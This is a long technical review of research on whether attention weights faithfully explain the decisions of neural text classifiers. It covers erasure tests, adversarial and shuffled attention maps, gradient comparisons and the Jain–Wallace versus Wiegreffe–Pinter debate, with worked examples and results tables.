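| Dataset | Only the top sentence | Only the random sentence | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

If attention ranked sentences perfectly, the second column would be close to zero, and on IMDB it nearly is. On Amazon, in about a quarter of the reviews where exactly one of the two removals changed the label, removing the random sentence changed it.

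In 84 to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the label. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly because texts contain repetition. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to identify the topic. They still found the result surprising because these networks usually weight ten sentences or fewer.

### Removing items until the label changes

Removing one item can't show whether attention identifies a group of items that together decide the label. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items in order, starting with the highest weight, until the label changed. If the ranking is good, this should take few removals. Ideally they would have compared the result with the smallest set of items whose removal changes the label, but a text with 100 words has about 10³⁰ subsets. They compared attention with three other rankings instead:

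- a random order
- the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight, from highest to lowest
- that gradient multiplied by the attention weight

If another ranking changes the label after fewer removals than the attention ranking, the top items in the attention ranking weren't the smallest set whose removal changes the label. Even if the attention ranking needs the fewest removals, its top items may not be that set, because all four rankings might miss it.

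The attention ranking usually needed fewer removals to change the decision than the random order did. But for 10 of the 16 networks with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention in more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often reduced the number of removals slightly further.

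Whichever ranking set the order of removal, many items had to be removed before the label changed. In some networks, the typical text kept its label until nearly all of its items were gone. Flat networks often weight hundreds of words, most of them with tiny weights, so a heatmap shows a few dark words on a pale background. Serrano and Smith found that in many cases they had to remove many of the pale words before the label changed. They also point out that an explanation of hundreds of words would be of little use to a person, even if it were the smallest possible one.

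(They left out texts with only one item. If the label survived until the last item, they replaced the weighted sum with a vector of zeros, and they also left out any text whose label didn't change even then.)

### Weight and influence

Much of this follows from the arithmetic of the output layer. With two labels and a linear output layer, the class score, or logit, is

S = Σ_t α_t s_t, where s_t = θ · h_t

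Here s_t is the polarity score that a heatmap leaves out. A positive S means a positive label. If we remove item r and rescale the other weights, the logit becomes

S′ = (S − α_r s_r) / (1 − α_r)

and the change is

S′ − S = α_r / (1 − α_r) × (S − s_r)

The effect of removing an item is the product of two factors. One depends only on the item's weight, and the other is the difference between the logit of the whole text and the item's own polarity score. Removing an item with a large weight therefore has little effect if its polarity score is close to the logit of the whole text.

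Suppose a text has three items with weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and polarity scores of 0.1, −3.0 and 0.5. The logit is 0.06 − 0.90 + 0.05 = −0.79, so the label is negative and the probability of a positive label is 31%.

| Item removed | Weight | Polarity score | Logit after removal | Probability of positive | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.1 | −2.13 | 11% | 0.033 |
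| Second | 0.30 | −3.0 | +0.16 | 54% | 0.027 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.5 | −0.93 | 28% | 0.001 |

The first item has twice the attention weight of the second, but removing the first makes the network more confident in the negative label. Removing the second flips the decision. A reader of the heatmap would probably take the first item as the main reason for the negative label, although its contribution to the logit (+0.06) slightly favours the positive label.

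The first item affects the output by reducing the second item's share of the attention weight. The second item gets only 30% when the first holds 60%. Removing the first item raises the second's share to 75% and lowers the logit.

In this example, the attention ranking agrees with only one of the two measures of change, the divergence, which is largest when the first item is removed. But divergence ignores direction, so a removal that strengthens the decision counts the same as one that weakens it. Serrano and Smith's finding that removing the most attended item usually causes the larger divergence therefore doesn't show that this item usually supports the predicted label.

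It is also unsurprising that removing the top item usually has more effect than removing a random one. The first factor is 1 for a weight of 0.5 and 0.11 for a weight of 0.1, so removing the heavier item would change the logit about nine times as much on average, even if the weights were unrelated to polarity.

The formula also shows why single removals rarely flip a decision. For a negative label to become positive, S − α_r s_r must be above zero, which means that the remaining items must together favour a positive label. If every sentence of a review is negative, no single removal can change the label, and neither can any set of removals that leaves at least one sentence. The texts in the "neither" column may simply be consistent. (With more than two labels, the same reasoning applies to the difference between the scores of two labels, plus any constants in the output layer.)

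The gradient ranking does better in the three-item example. For the negative label, the gradient with respect to each weight is proportional to −s_t, so the second item ranks first, and removing it alone flips the decision. The attention ranking puts the first item ahead of the second, and the label changes only after both are removed.

This comparison is somewhat circular. The gradient describes how the output responds to a small change in an attention weight, and the test changes attention weights, so we would expect a ranking that includes the gradient to predict the result better. The comparison is still a fair test of heatmap readers' assumption that the weight alone is enough.

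In the flat networks without an encoder, each hidden state comes from a single word, so these networks show the effect of the missing factor separately. The table gives the percentage of cases in which removing only the first word in each ranking flipped the decision.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.5 | 4.8 | 21.2 |
| IMDB | 27.9 | 11.4 | 36.8 |
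| Amazon | 27.3 | 19.9 | 39.7 |
| Yelp | 15.5 | 7.4 | 28.6 |

On all four datasets, the product of attention weight and gradient found a deciding word more often than either did alone. The gradient alone did worst, probably because it can rank a word first for its strong polarity even if the word has almost no attention weight. In 14 of the 24 other networks, the first item in the gradient ranking also flipped fewer decisions than the first in the attention ranking, while the product did better than attention in all 24. The gradient's advantage in the longer test must therefore come mostly from texts that need several removals.

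*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) compares these kinds of explanation mathematically for a text classifier with one attention layer that has several heads. It concludes that gradients, and methods that change the input, give more insight than attention weights alone.

The weights still do better than a random ranking because of how they are trained. In Sun and Lu's account of classifiers without an encoder, a word's attention score rises when α(s − S) has the same sign as the correct label. Removing the word changes S by −α(s − S)/(1 − α), so training moves weight towards words whose removal would hurt a correct prediction. But each word has one attention score for all texts, so its weight in a single review can be a poor guide to the effect of removing it there.

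### Information spread by the encoder

The decomposition treats each hidden state as a unit, but with a recurrent encoder, a hidden state also carries information about other words. This is a second reason why removing a heavily weighted position may have little effect on the decision.

In the running example, "the plot was dull", the polarity scores were −2 at "dull", −1 at "plot" and 0 at the other two words. Setting the weight of "dull" to zero moves the logit from −1.73 to −0.58, and the probability of a positive label from 15% to 36%. The classifier still labels the review negative because of the hidden state at "plot". But "plot" is a neutral word, and its score may be negative only because the encoder read "dull" before producing that hidden state. If so, deleting "dull" from the text and rerunning the whole network would bring the logit to about zero. In that case, the weight of 0.81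 was a reasonable guide to the word's importance, although the erasure test makes it look too high.

The opposite error is also possible, because the network may put its weight on a position whose information came from another position. Serrano and Smith mention a known case from machine translation, where recurrent encoders move a word's information to a neighbouring position, so the attention weights appear to be off by one word.

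Serrano and Smith compared classifiers with recurrent encoders, convolutional encoders and no encoder to see whether encoders spread information. In the flat networks, far fewer words had to be removed to change the decision with convolutional encoders than with recurrent ones, and fewer still without an encoder. On Amazon reviews, for instance, at most 12.4% of texts in the flat network without an encoder needed more than half their words removed, whichever ranking was used. The difference between recurrent and convolutional encoders was much smaller in the hierarchical networks. Serrano and Smith think this is because a text has few sentences, so a convolutional encoder, which reaches two sentences on each side, covers much of it.

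Without an encoder, attention generally ranked the items at least as well as the gradient did. This is the study's strongest evidence that the problem comes partly from what the weights are applied to.

The results for single removals need more care. The next table shows how often removing the top item flipped the decision, in per cent.

| Network | Dataset | Recurrent encoder | Convolutional encoder | No encoder |
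|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Yahoo Answers | 9.2 | 4.5 | 20.7 |
| | IMDB | 14.4 | 18.1 | 41.4 |
| | Amazon | 10.3 | 17.5 | 39.6 |
| | Yelp | 10.4 | 14.4 | 26.4 |
| Flat | Yahoo Answers | 9.3 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| | IMDB | 14.6 | 17.5 | 27.9 |
| | Amazon | 7.9 | 8.1 | 27.3 |
| | Yelp | 8.3 | 12.9 | 15.5 |

On the three review datasets, removing the most attended item flips more decisions as the encoder mixes in less context, but so does removing a random item. In the hierarchical networks on Amazon, removing a random sentence flipped the decision in 5.4% of reviews with a recurrent encoder and 19.8% without an encoder. In both cases, removing the most attended sentence flipped about twice as many decisions as removing a random one. The networks without an encoder change their decisions more easily whichever item we remove, so the increase doesn't show that attention becomes a better guide.

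Yahoo Answers is an exception, and the order is reversed in the flat networks. Serrano and Smith suggest that words such as "basketball" identify a topic clearly, whereas "like" and "love" do little to separate a rating of 8 from a rating of 9. Decisions about topics may therefore be harder to change even without an encoder.

Forcing most attention weights to exactly zero leaves a shorter list of positions that is easier to read, but the hidden states at those positions can still depend on words whose own weight is zero.

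Serrano and Smith limit their claims to what they tested, which was text classification with additive attention, and only the last attention layer. They did not test the scaled dot-product attention or multiple heads of a transformer. Decision flips would also be a poor measure for translation or next-word prediction, since almost any removal might change the output. They count an item as important only if it affects the most probable label, although one could reasonably want attention to identify items that push towards any label. They conclude that attention weights are a noisy guide to the importance of hidden states and shouldn't be used to justify a decision.

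### Making hidden states more distinct

If the hidden states at different positions are similar, it hardly matters how the network distributes its weight among them. If they are all identical, every s_r equals S, so the second factor in the removal formula is zero and no removal has any effect. Mohankumar and colleagues argue that the hidden states in ordinary LSTM classifiers are similar enough that the attention weights mean little.

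Their evidence, the high conicity of the hidden states, is suggestive. But even the highest conicity on their sentiment datasets, 0.69, corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees from the mean, so the hidden states are far from identical. Their differences matter for the label only in the direction of θ. The spread of the polarity scores s_t within each text would measure those differences directly.

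Besides the network with a penalty on conicity, Mohankumar and colleagues built one that separates the hidden states by construction. The LSTM first computes a provisional hidden state ĥ_t in the usual way. It then subtracts the part of ĥ_t that lies along the sum of the earlier hidden states, h̄_t:

h_t = ĥ_t − (ĥ_t · h̄_t / h̄_t · h̄_t) h̄_t

The resulting vector is at right angles to the average of all the vectors before it. This reduced conicity to between 0.16 and 0.28 on the sentiment datasets, while the penalty reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.20.

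Mohankumar and colleagues then repeated Serrano and Smith's test, removing hidden states in order of attention weight, highest first. On several datasets, the ordinary LSTM's label changed only after a large fraction of its hidden states had been removed, while both modified networks changed their label much sooner. This result alone could mean that the modified networks' labels are easier to change, as they were in the networks without an encoder. The researchers also shuffled the attention weights at random among the positions. On several datasets, this barely changed the ordinary LSTM's output but considerably changed the output of the modified networks. Which positions received which weights therefore mattered more in the modified networks.

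Further support comes from the small sets of words that were enough to keep the prediction nearly unchanged. Across eight classification datasets, the network with the penalty gave these words 54% more attention on average than the ordinary LSTM did. Part of the increase came from longer sets. On Amazon, the selected words' share of attention rose from 34.6% to 39.6%, but their share of the text rose from 16.2% to 24.0%, so the attention per word fell. Relative to their share of the text, the selected words received more attention on six of the eight datasets. The largest relative increase was on sentences from film reviews, where these words received about 1.5 times their proportional share of attention in the ordinary LSTM and 3.6 times in the network with the penalty.

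Hidden states that point in different directions can still depend on words several positions back, because both modified networks keep the LSTM's memory cell, which carries information from earlier words forward. The changes make the weights a better guide to which hidden states matter, but finding out which words matter still requires a separate test.

A classifier with attention but no recurrent encoder is a simpler option for some tasks. Each of its attention weights belongs to a single word. Mohankumar and colleagues also trained one of these. On their two film-review datasets, its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the network with the penalty and at most 1.7 points below the ordinary LSTM. On Yelp and Amazon, it was 2.8 and 5.9 points less accurate than the ordinary LSTM, so context is clearly useful there.

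All of these are new classifiers with their own predictions. If an organisation already uses an ordinary LSTM, the heatmaps of a retrained network don't explain the decisions of the old one.

### Removing sentences from court cases

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* applies a removal check to a more recent design. The model reads the description of a court case and predicts which statutes are relevant. A pretrained encoder, Sentence-BERT, separately converts each sentence into a vector. For every statute, three attention heads compare its text with these vectors, and the explanation is the sentence with the highest weight in each head. The same sentence often has the highest weight in more than one head, so an explanation has one to three sentences.

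This design avoids one of the two problems because no information passes between sentences before the attention step, so the weight on a sentence vector is a weight on that sentence alone. Deleting a sentence also has the same effect as setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others, except in cases longer than the model's limit of 150 sentences, where the deletion brings in a sentence from beyond the limit. The weights still omit the polarity factor, and the output passes through an additional non-linear layer, so the logit isn't a simple sum over sentences.

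The check measures the share of predictions that disappear when the explanation is deleted from the case (the necessity factor) and the share that remain when the model receives only the explanation (the sufficiency factor).

| Dataset | Possible statutes | Predictions | Necessity factor | Sufficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian courts | 100 | 59,087 | 0.430 | 0.709 |
| European Court of Human Rights | 10 | 1,657 | 0.122 | 0.902 |

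The Indian test cases have 57 sentences on average. Deleting at most three highlighted sentences per case removed 43% of the predictions, which suggests that those sentences often mattered. In the European cases, the same deletion removed only 12%, although the highlighted sentences alone were nearly always enough to produce the prediction. The paper's explanation is that the case descriptions are long and repetitive, so other sentences may support the same prediction.

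Neither figure has a baseline, because the paper doesn't report the results of deleting up to three random sentences or of giving the model only random ones. The second comparison is especially important for the European cases. With only ten articles to choose from, a model may predict a common article from almost any few sentences of a case. Training also weighted relevant statutes three times as heavily as irrelevant ones, which makes the model more likely to predict that a statute is relevant. A sufficiency factor of 0.902 would mean much more if random sentences scored 0.3 than if they scored 0.85.

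A fair baseline would be to delete as many sentences as each explanation contains, chosen at random from the rest of the same case, and to repeat this several times with new random choices. Deleting the same number of sentences with the highest gradient × attention scores would show whether sentences with lower attention weights mattered more.

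## If a very different attention map gives the same prediction, what did the first one explain?

Erasure tests remove the text a classifier attends to most and measure how it behaves without it. Jain and Wallace kept the text the same and changed only the attention weights. For the film complaint in which the original weights emphasised "waste", they found another set that emphasises "was" and still gives an output of 0.01. Someone who saw only the second heatmap would attribute the negative label to "was". Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible, so presenting either map as the reason for the prediction is misleading.

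Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with two objections and four tests. Their results support some of the original claims and weaken others, and several of their numbers support the original paper more than their title suggests.

### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out scores

If attention shows which words a prediction depends on, it should roughly agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared it with two. One was the size of the output's gradient with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. For the other, called leave-one-out, they deleted one word at a time, ran the whole network again and measured the change in the output as a total variation distance:

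TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

Here p_k and q_k are the probabilities of label k before and after the change. The distance runs from 0 to 1. With two labels, it is the absolute change in either label's probability, so a move from 31% to 36% gives 0.05.

They used Kendall's τ to compare two rankings of the same words. It is the share of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in different orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

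They revised the paper after an online discussion, and the averages below come from the revised version. A range means the two classes had different averages. SST consists of sentences from film reviews, and the diabetes and anaemia tasks use hospital discharge summaries.

| Dataset | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
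| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| AG News (business or world) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anaemia (acute or chronic) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected for unrelated rankings. With the averaging encoder, which transforms each word separately, they agree on about 83% of pairs.

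Much of this gap comes from how the two models compute their output. In the averaging variant, word t can affect the output only through its own hidden state, which the layer multiplies by α_t. Its gradient therefore contains α_t as a factor, which guarantees some correlation between gradients and weights. In a recurrent network, changing one word also alters the hidden states at other positions, so a word can have a large gradient and a small weight. Jain and Wallace suspect the same cause.

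Kendall's τ has a weakness here because it counts every pair of words equally. The average review in Jain and Wallace's IMDB set has 179 words, which form 15,931 pairs, and 94% of those pairs contain none of the five most attended words. Two measures could agree perfectly about the top five and still have a low τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. On average, the τ between those two was more than 0.2 higher than the τ between attention and leave-one-out scores.

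This defence is reasonable but incomplete. Unimportant words may have small, real effects that both gradients and deletion pick up. As Jain and Wallace admit, attention may still agree with the other measures about the top few words. It is also unclear how high a correlation would have to be. Wiegreffe and Pinter nevertheless found this part of the paper convincing and directed their reply at the rest.

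### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

For the other half of their argument, Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights while keeping the hidden states and output layer fixed. They first shuffled each text's weights randomly among its words 100 times and took the median change in the output. For the film complaint, the median was 0.006. In every kind of task, they found texts where one word had held a large share of the weight but shuffling made little difference to the output.

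They then searched for the most different map that would leave the prediction alone. In symbols, for original weights α and new weights α̃, the search was to

maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to TVD(ŷ(α̃), ŷ(α)) ≤ ε

where ŷ is the network's output and ε is the largest change that still counts as no change. They set ε to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JSD, reaches its maximum of 0.69 only if the two maps share no words. For a significant number of texts the search got close to that maximum. Texts whose original weights were concentrated on one word were slightly harder to manipulate, but only slightly.

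The main exception was the diabetes task. For patients whom the network labelled diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search couldn't find a very different map that gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that strongly indicate diabetes. If those words get too little weight, the predicted probability falls.

The tolerance of 0.01 is also looser for confident predictions, such as the one for the film complaint. If the original output is 0.01, any output from 0 to 0.02 passes, so the logit, originally −4.6, can take any value below about −3.9. If the original output is 0.50, the logit has to stay within 0.04 of zero. Confident predictions therefore allow a much wider range of alternative maps. Reporting the change in the logit as well would show whether the new weights made no difference or changed the logit while the probability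 barely moved.

### Why the alternatives exist

With two labels and a linear output layer, the weights affect the prediction only through the logit S, the weighted sum of the polarity scores. To give the same prediction, a text's T weights must sum to one and produce the same S. These two equations leave T − 2 dimensions in which the weights can vary without changing the prediction, or 177 for a 179-word review. Wiegreffe and Pinter make the same point in words and say it is no surprise that the search succeeded.

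The three-item text with polarity scores of 0.1, −3.0 and 0.5 has one free dimension, so we can list the possibilities.

| Map | First item | Second item | Third item | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.79 |
| Nothing on the first item | 0 | 0.369 | 0.631 | −0.79 |
| Nothing on the third item | 0.713 | 0.287 | 0 | −0.79 |

Every map with this logit is a mixture of the last two rows. The original map and the one below it look very different, with a divergence of 0.32, nearly half the maximum. The item with the most weight in one has no weight in the other.

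But the second item, whose removal flips the decision, has between 0.29 and 0.37 of the weight in every possible map. The alternatives differ mainly in how much weight they give the first and third items. Those two have similar polarity scores, so exchanging their weights makes little difference. For instance, swapping the original 0.60 and 0.10 moves the probability of a positive label only from 31% to 36%.

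In a longer text, the prediction would constrain the second item's weight less. If a fourth item also had a score of −3.0, weight could move from the second to the fourth without changing the logit. A review that makes the same complaint four times allows many such shifts, and a recurrent encoder allows more because it gives different positions similar hidden states.

Because the attention weights are non-negative and sum to one, the logit is a weighted average of the words' polarity scores and lies between the lowest and the highest. Moving nearly all the weight off the highlighted words can preserve the prediction only if the original logit lies between the lowest and highest scores of the remaining words. In a film review it usually does. In a diabetic patient's record, the few words that indicate diabetes may be the only ones with high scores, and then no reweighting of the other words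 can reproduce the prediction. This would explain the exception that Jain and Wallace found.

More labels also leave less room to change the attention weights without changing the prediction. With K labels, the probabilities fix K − 1 differences between class scores, so the weights can vary in only T − K dimensions. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling the weights had much more effect on questions about CNN news articles, the task with the most open-ended answers. They also note that the alternative maps for question answering tend to move to another occurrence of the right word. For example, one short text says that John travelled to the garden and that Sandra travelled to the garden, so weight on either "garden" can supply the answer to "Where is Sandra?"

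### Equal weights

The first of the four tests in the reply checks whether a task needs attention at all. Wiegreffe and Pinter reproduced the LSTM classifiers for six of the datasets, then trained the same network with every position's weight fixed at 1/T, where T is the number of positions. The table gives F1 scores.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
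| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

They conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and drop the two news datasets from their remaining tests. They argue that finding a different map with the same output on those datasets is no evidence against attention, because the network hardly needed the weights.

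The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. They dropped 20 Newsgroups but kept SST, which they call borderline, although its difference is only 0.001 larger. The inference also has a gap, because the equal-weights network was trained separately. Its success shows that a network can learn the task without learned attention weights, but the network that has them may still depend on them. Setting that network's attention weights to 1/T after training and measuring how much its outputs change would test this.

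If equal attention weights do as well on a task as learned ones, accuracy is no reason to think that the colours in a heatmap mark anything the classifier had to find.

### Variation between training runs

A difference between two attention maps is hard to judge without knowing how much maps vary from one training run to the next. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters, and compared their maps with the original network's.

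The maps were surprisingly stable from run to run on SST, but on the diabetes task the maps for records labelled negative varied a good deal even though nobody was trying to change them. The large divergences Jain and Wallace found for the same records are therefore less remarkable than they looked.

The baseline is a good idea, but it is less clear what it shows about attention. If two training runs produce classifiers with the same accuracy but different maps, a developer who retrains the network gets a different "explanation" for the same record. The two networks may really use different words, in which case this is harmless, or the weights may be partly arbitrary. Comparing the maps alone can't show which is true, but an erasure test on each network would help. In a joint 2023 talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe gave high variation between seeds as one reason to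 read the results as evidence against attention as explanation.

### Training a network to attend elsewhere

Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, and no attention layer had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter regard this as far too much freedom. Their own adversary is a complete network with one set of parameters for all texts. They trained it to imitate the original network's outputs while attending to different words, by minimising

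TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary and b the original, or base, network. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. It grows large when the adversary puts weight on words to which the base network gave almost none. A larger λ means a stronger push towards different maps, and with λ at zero the adversary only imitates.

The next table compares pure imitation with the most accurate adversary whose maps differed from the originals by more than 0.4 on average.

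| Dataset | F1, imitation only | F1, different maps | Output change (TVD), imitation only | Output change (TVD), different maps | Map difference (JSD), imitation only | Map difference (JSD), different maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.405 |
| SST | 0.816 | 0.823 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.075 | 0.514 |
| Diabetes | 0.779 | 0.775 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.098 | 0.409 |
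| Anaemia | 0.936 | 0.942 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.481 |

For scale, moving 58% of a map's weight to words that had none, and leaving the rest unchanged, would give a divergence of 0.405.

These figures mostly support Jain and Wallace. On IMDB, the different maps did not lower F1, and they changed the output by only 0.003 more than imitation alone does. When trained to diverge more, the IMDB adversary reached a divergence of 0.615, or 89% of the maximum, and still scored 0.905. At 0.691, when its maps had practically nothing in common with the originals, it scored 0.888, slightly more than the network with equal weights. The adversary again had more difficulty on Diabetes, where the score fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646.

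Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge this. They plotted output change against map difference as λ grew. A curve that stays low for a long time means that the maps are easy to manipulate, and most of their curves did. But the text-by-text search lay well below the curves, changing the maps more for a smaller effect on the output, so they call the extent of manipulability in the earlier paper "a considerable exaggeration". (For SST they picked the best training epoch by its score on the test set, which makes that adversary look a little better than it should.)

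They illustrate the difference with a phrase from a film review, "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". The text-by-text search put all the attention weight on one word. The trained adversary could not shift the weights as far and kept several words above 0.1. All three networks gave the review a positive score above 0.998, so here too the logit could change considerably with little effect on the score.

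The imitation-only columns support the other side. A network trained only to match the base network's outputs ends up with very similar attention maps, with a divergence between 0.04 and 0.10. Training apparently leads to much the same weights unless someone deliberately steers it toward different ones, so the weights are not a random choice among the many that would give the same predictions.

### Borrowed weights in a network without context

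For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the LSTM with a small network that transforms each word without information from its neighbours. They fixed the network's attention weights for each text and trained the rest of it. If the weights mark informative words, they should help the network classify the texts. The adversaries in the table use λ = 0.001. The last row gives the F1 score for labelling every test text positive, calculated from the class sizes.

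| Source of the weights | IMDB | SST | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the context-free network itself | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Base LSTM | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Adversary | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |
| Every text labelled positive | 0.665 | 0.666 | 0.330 | 0.777 |

A network that processes each word without its context scored highest with the LSTM's attention weights on three datasets, and within 0.001 of its best on the fourth. With those weights, it matched the full LSTM on IMDB (0.905 against 0.902). This is the strongest result in attention's favour, because arbitrary weights would not help a different network.

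The adversary's weights performed worse than equal weights on both film-review datasets, and on IMDB they were hardly better than no classifier. On the diabetes task they performed poorly but still beat equal weights, so the paper's remark that adversarial weights are "usually completely incapable" of guiding the simpler network is too strong for that task.

Anaemia is the clear exception, since the adversary's weights worked as well as the LSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest this is partly because the data contain more positive than negative cases, and each positive case has a handful of telling words that are hard for an adversary to avoid. They also note that the adversary's maps were closer to the originals, at about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 elsewhere, but a difference that small can't account for much. Class balance alone can't explain the result either, because the score of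 0.932 is far above the 0.777 for labelling every case positive. The adversary's weights probably still fell on words that distinguish the two kinds of anaemia, though perhaps not the same words the base network attended to.

The test measures how useful the weights are for predicting the label. It does not show whether the LSTM itself relied on the highlighted words, since the LSTM's outputs play no part in the comparison. The LSTM also processes the whole text, so its weights can carry information about context. For example, it might give "good" less weight after "not". The simpler network has no other access to context, which may be why the LSTM's weights did better than those the simpler network learned for itself.

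The IMDB adversary scored 0.905 as a classifier, even though the words it attended to were nearly useless by themselves. The missing information must have reached those positions through the encoder, so a low weight on a word does not prove that the model does not use it. A heatmap of this network's attention would direct the reader to almost irrelevant words, and the reader could not tell this from the network's accuracy.

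### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

One objection behind these tests is that an explanation can be good without being unique. For Wiegreffe and Pinter, this depends on the explanation's purpose. A second explanation does no harm if the goal is a plausible story that helps a user, but they accept that uniqueness is a sensible requirement if the goal is a faithful account of how inputs lead to outputs. If one classifier can produce several very different attention maps for the same prediction, then the maps don't show how it gets from the text to the label.

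Jain and Wallace had considered that attention might pick out one sufficient reason and leave out others. They would want the model to highlight all the plausible reasons, but concede that one sufficient reason may be enough for some purposes. Jain and Wiegreffe summarise a blog post that replied to early criticism. It accepted that several causes may well be valid, but questioned whether attention tells us which one the model used.

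The original attention weights are the ones the network computed. In the three-item text, they gave contributions of 0.06, −0.90 and 0.05 to the logit. Other weights could have given the same total, but that doesn't change what each item contributed to this prediction.

People who read a heatmap usually also infer that the output would have been different if the weight had been elsewhere. The shuffles and the adversarial search contradict that inference for many texts. They don't contradict the weaker claim about contributions, but calculating contributions requires the polarity scores as well as the weights. In the alternative map that gives the first item no weight, the contributions are 0, −1.11 and 0.32. The negative label therefore comes from the second item in both maps, even though neither gives it the most weight. Some of the disagreement between attention maps would disappear if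 researchers plotted contributions instead of weights.

The argument about "waste" and "was" also assumes that each weight belongs to a word. But if the encoder has copied information about "waste" into the hidden state at "was", the word "waste" could be responsible for the output under both maps. This weakens the claim that both maps can't be right about the model, but it strengthens the practical advice, because a reader who sees "was" in dark red can't tell that the colour stands for "waste".

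Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, also warn against reading a position's weight as the importance of a single word, so the two sides never really disagreed on this point.

### Can weights be separated from the network that computes them?

The other objection is that the network computes attention weights with parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that overwriting the weights breaks this connection, which made them interesting as an explanation.

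This objection has some merit. The attention score is a fixed function of the hidden state, so two positions with nearly identical hidden states must get nearly identical weights. The text-by-text search can give one of them a weight of 0.6 and the other zero, which the attention layer could not do. Jain and Wallace concede that their alternative weights may be unlikely under the network's own attention layer.

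Whether this objection matters depends on what one wants to know. Changing the weights by hand is an ordinary way to test how the output depends on them, given these hidden states, and Serrano and Smith did the same when they set weights to zero. But testing whether a trained classifier could attend so differently and still predict the same requires training one. The adversary in the reply was trained, and it matched the original predictions on all four datasets, although with less extreme maps. The objection therefore reduces the size of the original finding but does not refute it.

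The adversary also has a weakness. Its encoder is different too, so its map might correctly describe the computation of a different network. Jacovi and Goldberg make this explicit by listing the assumptions behind tests of faithfulness. The "model assumption" is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. The "prediction assumption" is that one model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. They connect Jain and Wallace's argument mainly with the prediction assumption, and the reply more with the model assumption.

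Neither assumption is obviously true. Suppose "dull" and "tedious" always occur together in a set of reviews. One classifier could use only "dull" and another only "tedious", and their predictions would be identical. A faithful method would give a different explanation for each classifier, and under the model assumption it would count as unfaithful for doing so. Jacovi and Goldberg present the assumptions for debate and don't claim that they hold.

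The context-free test shows that the words the IMDB adversary highlights carry almost no information about the label. Its map is therefore a poor guide to which words matter, even for the adversary's own predictions. This means an LSTM with attention can be accurate and still have a misleading map. Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such networks on these datasets, since the base LSTM's weights were good guides on all four. A developer could check a particular classifier by repeating the context-free test, which takes one extra training run.

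### The dispute after 2019

The exchange had begun with blog posts. According to Jain and Wiegreffe, the critics' first post objected to the rank correlations, the missing baselines and the detached weights. The reply agreed that the proper object of study is the attention layer rather than a single heatmap, and asked why researchers keep showing heatmaps for a handful of examples. It also admitted that the original paper had treated faithfulness as a requirement for any explanation without saying so clearly.

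*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same kind of adversarial training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The training did not produce different attention maps on these tasks, so the paper's comparison covers only classification. This failure fits the idea that tasks with more possible answers constrain the weights more, but it is weak evidence. A different training method might succeed, and sentence-pair tasks usually have only three labels.

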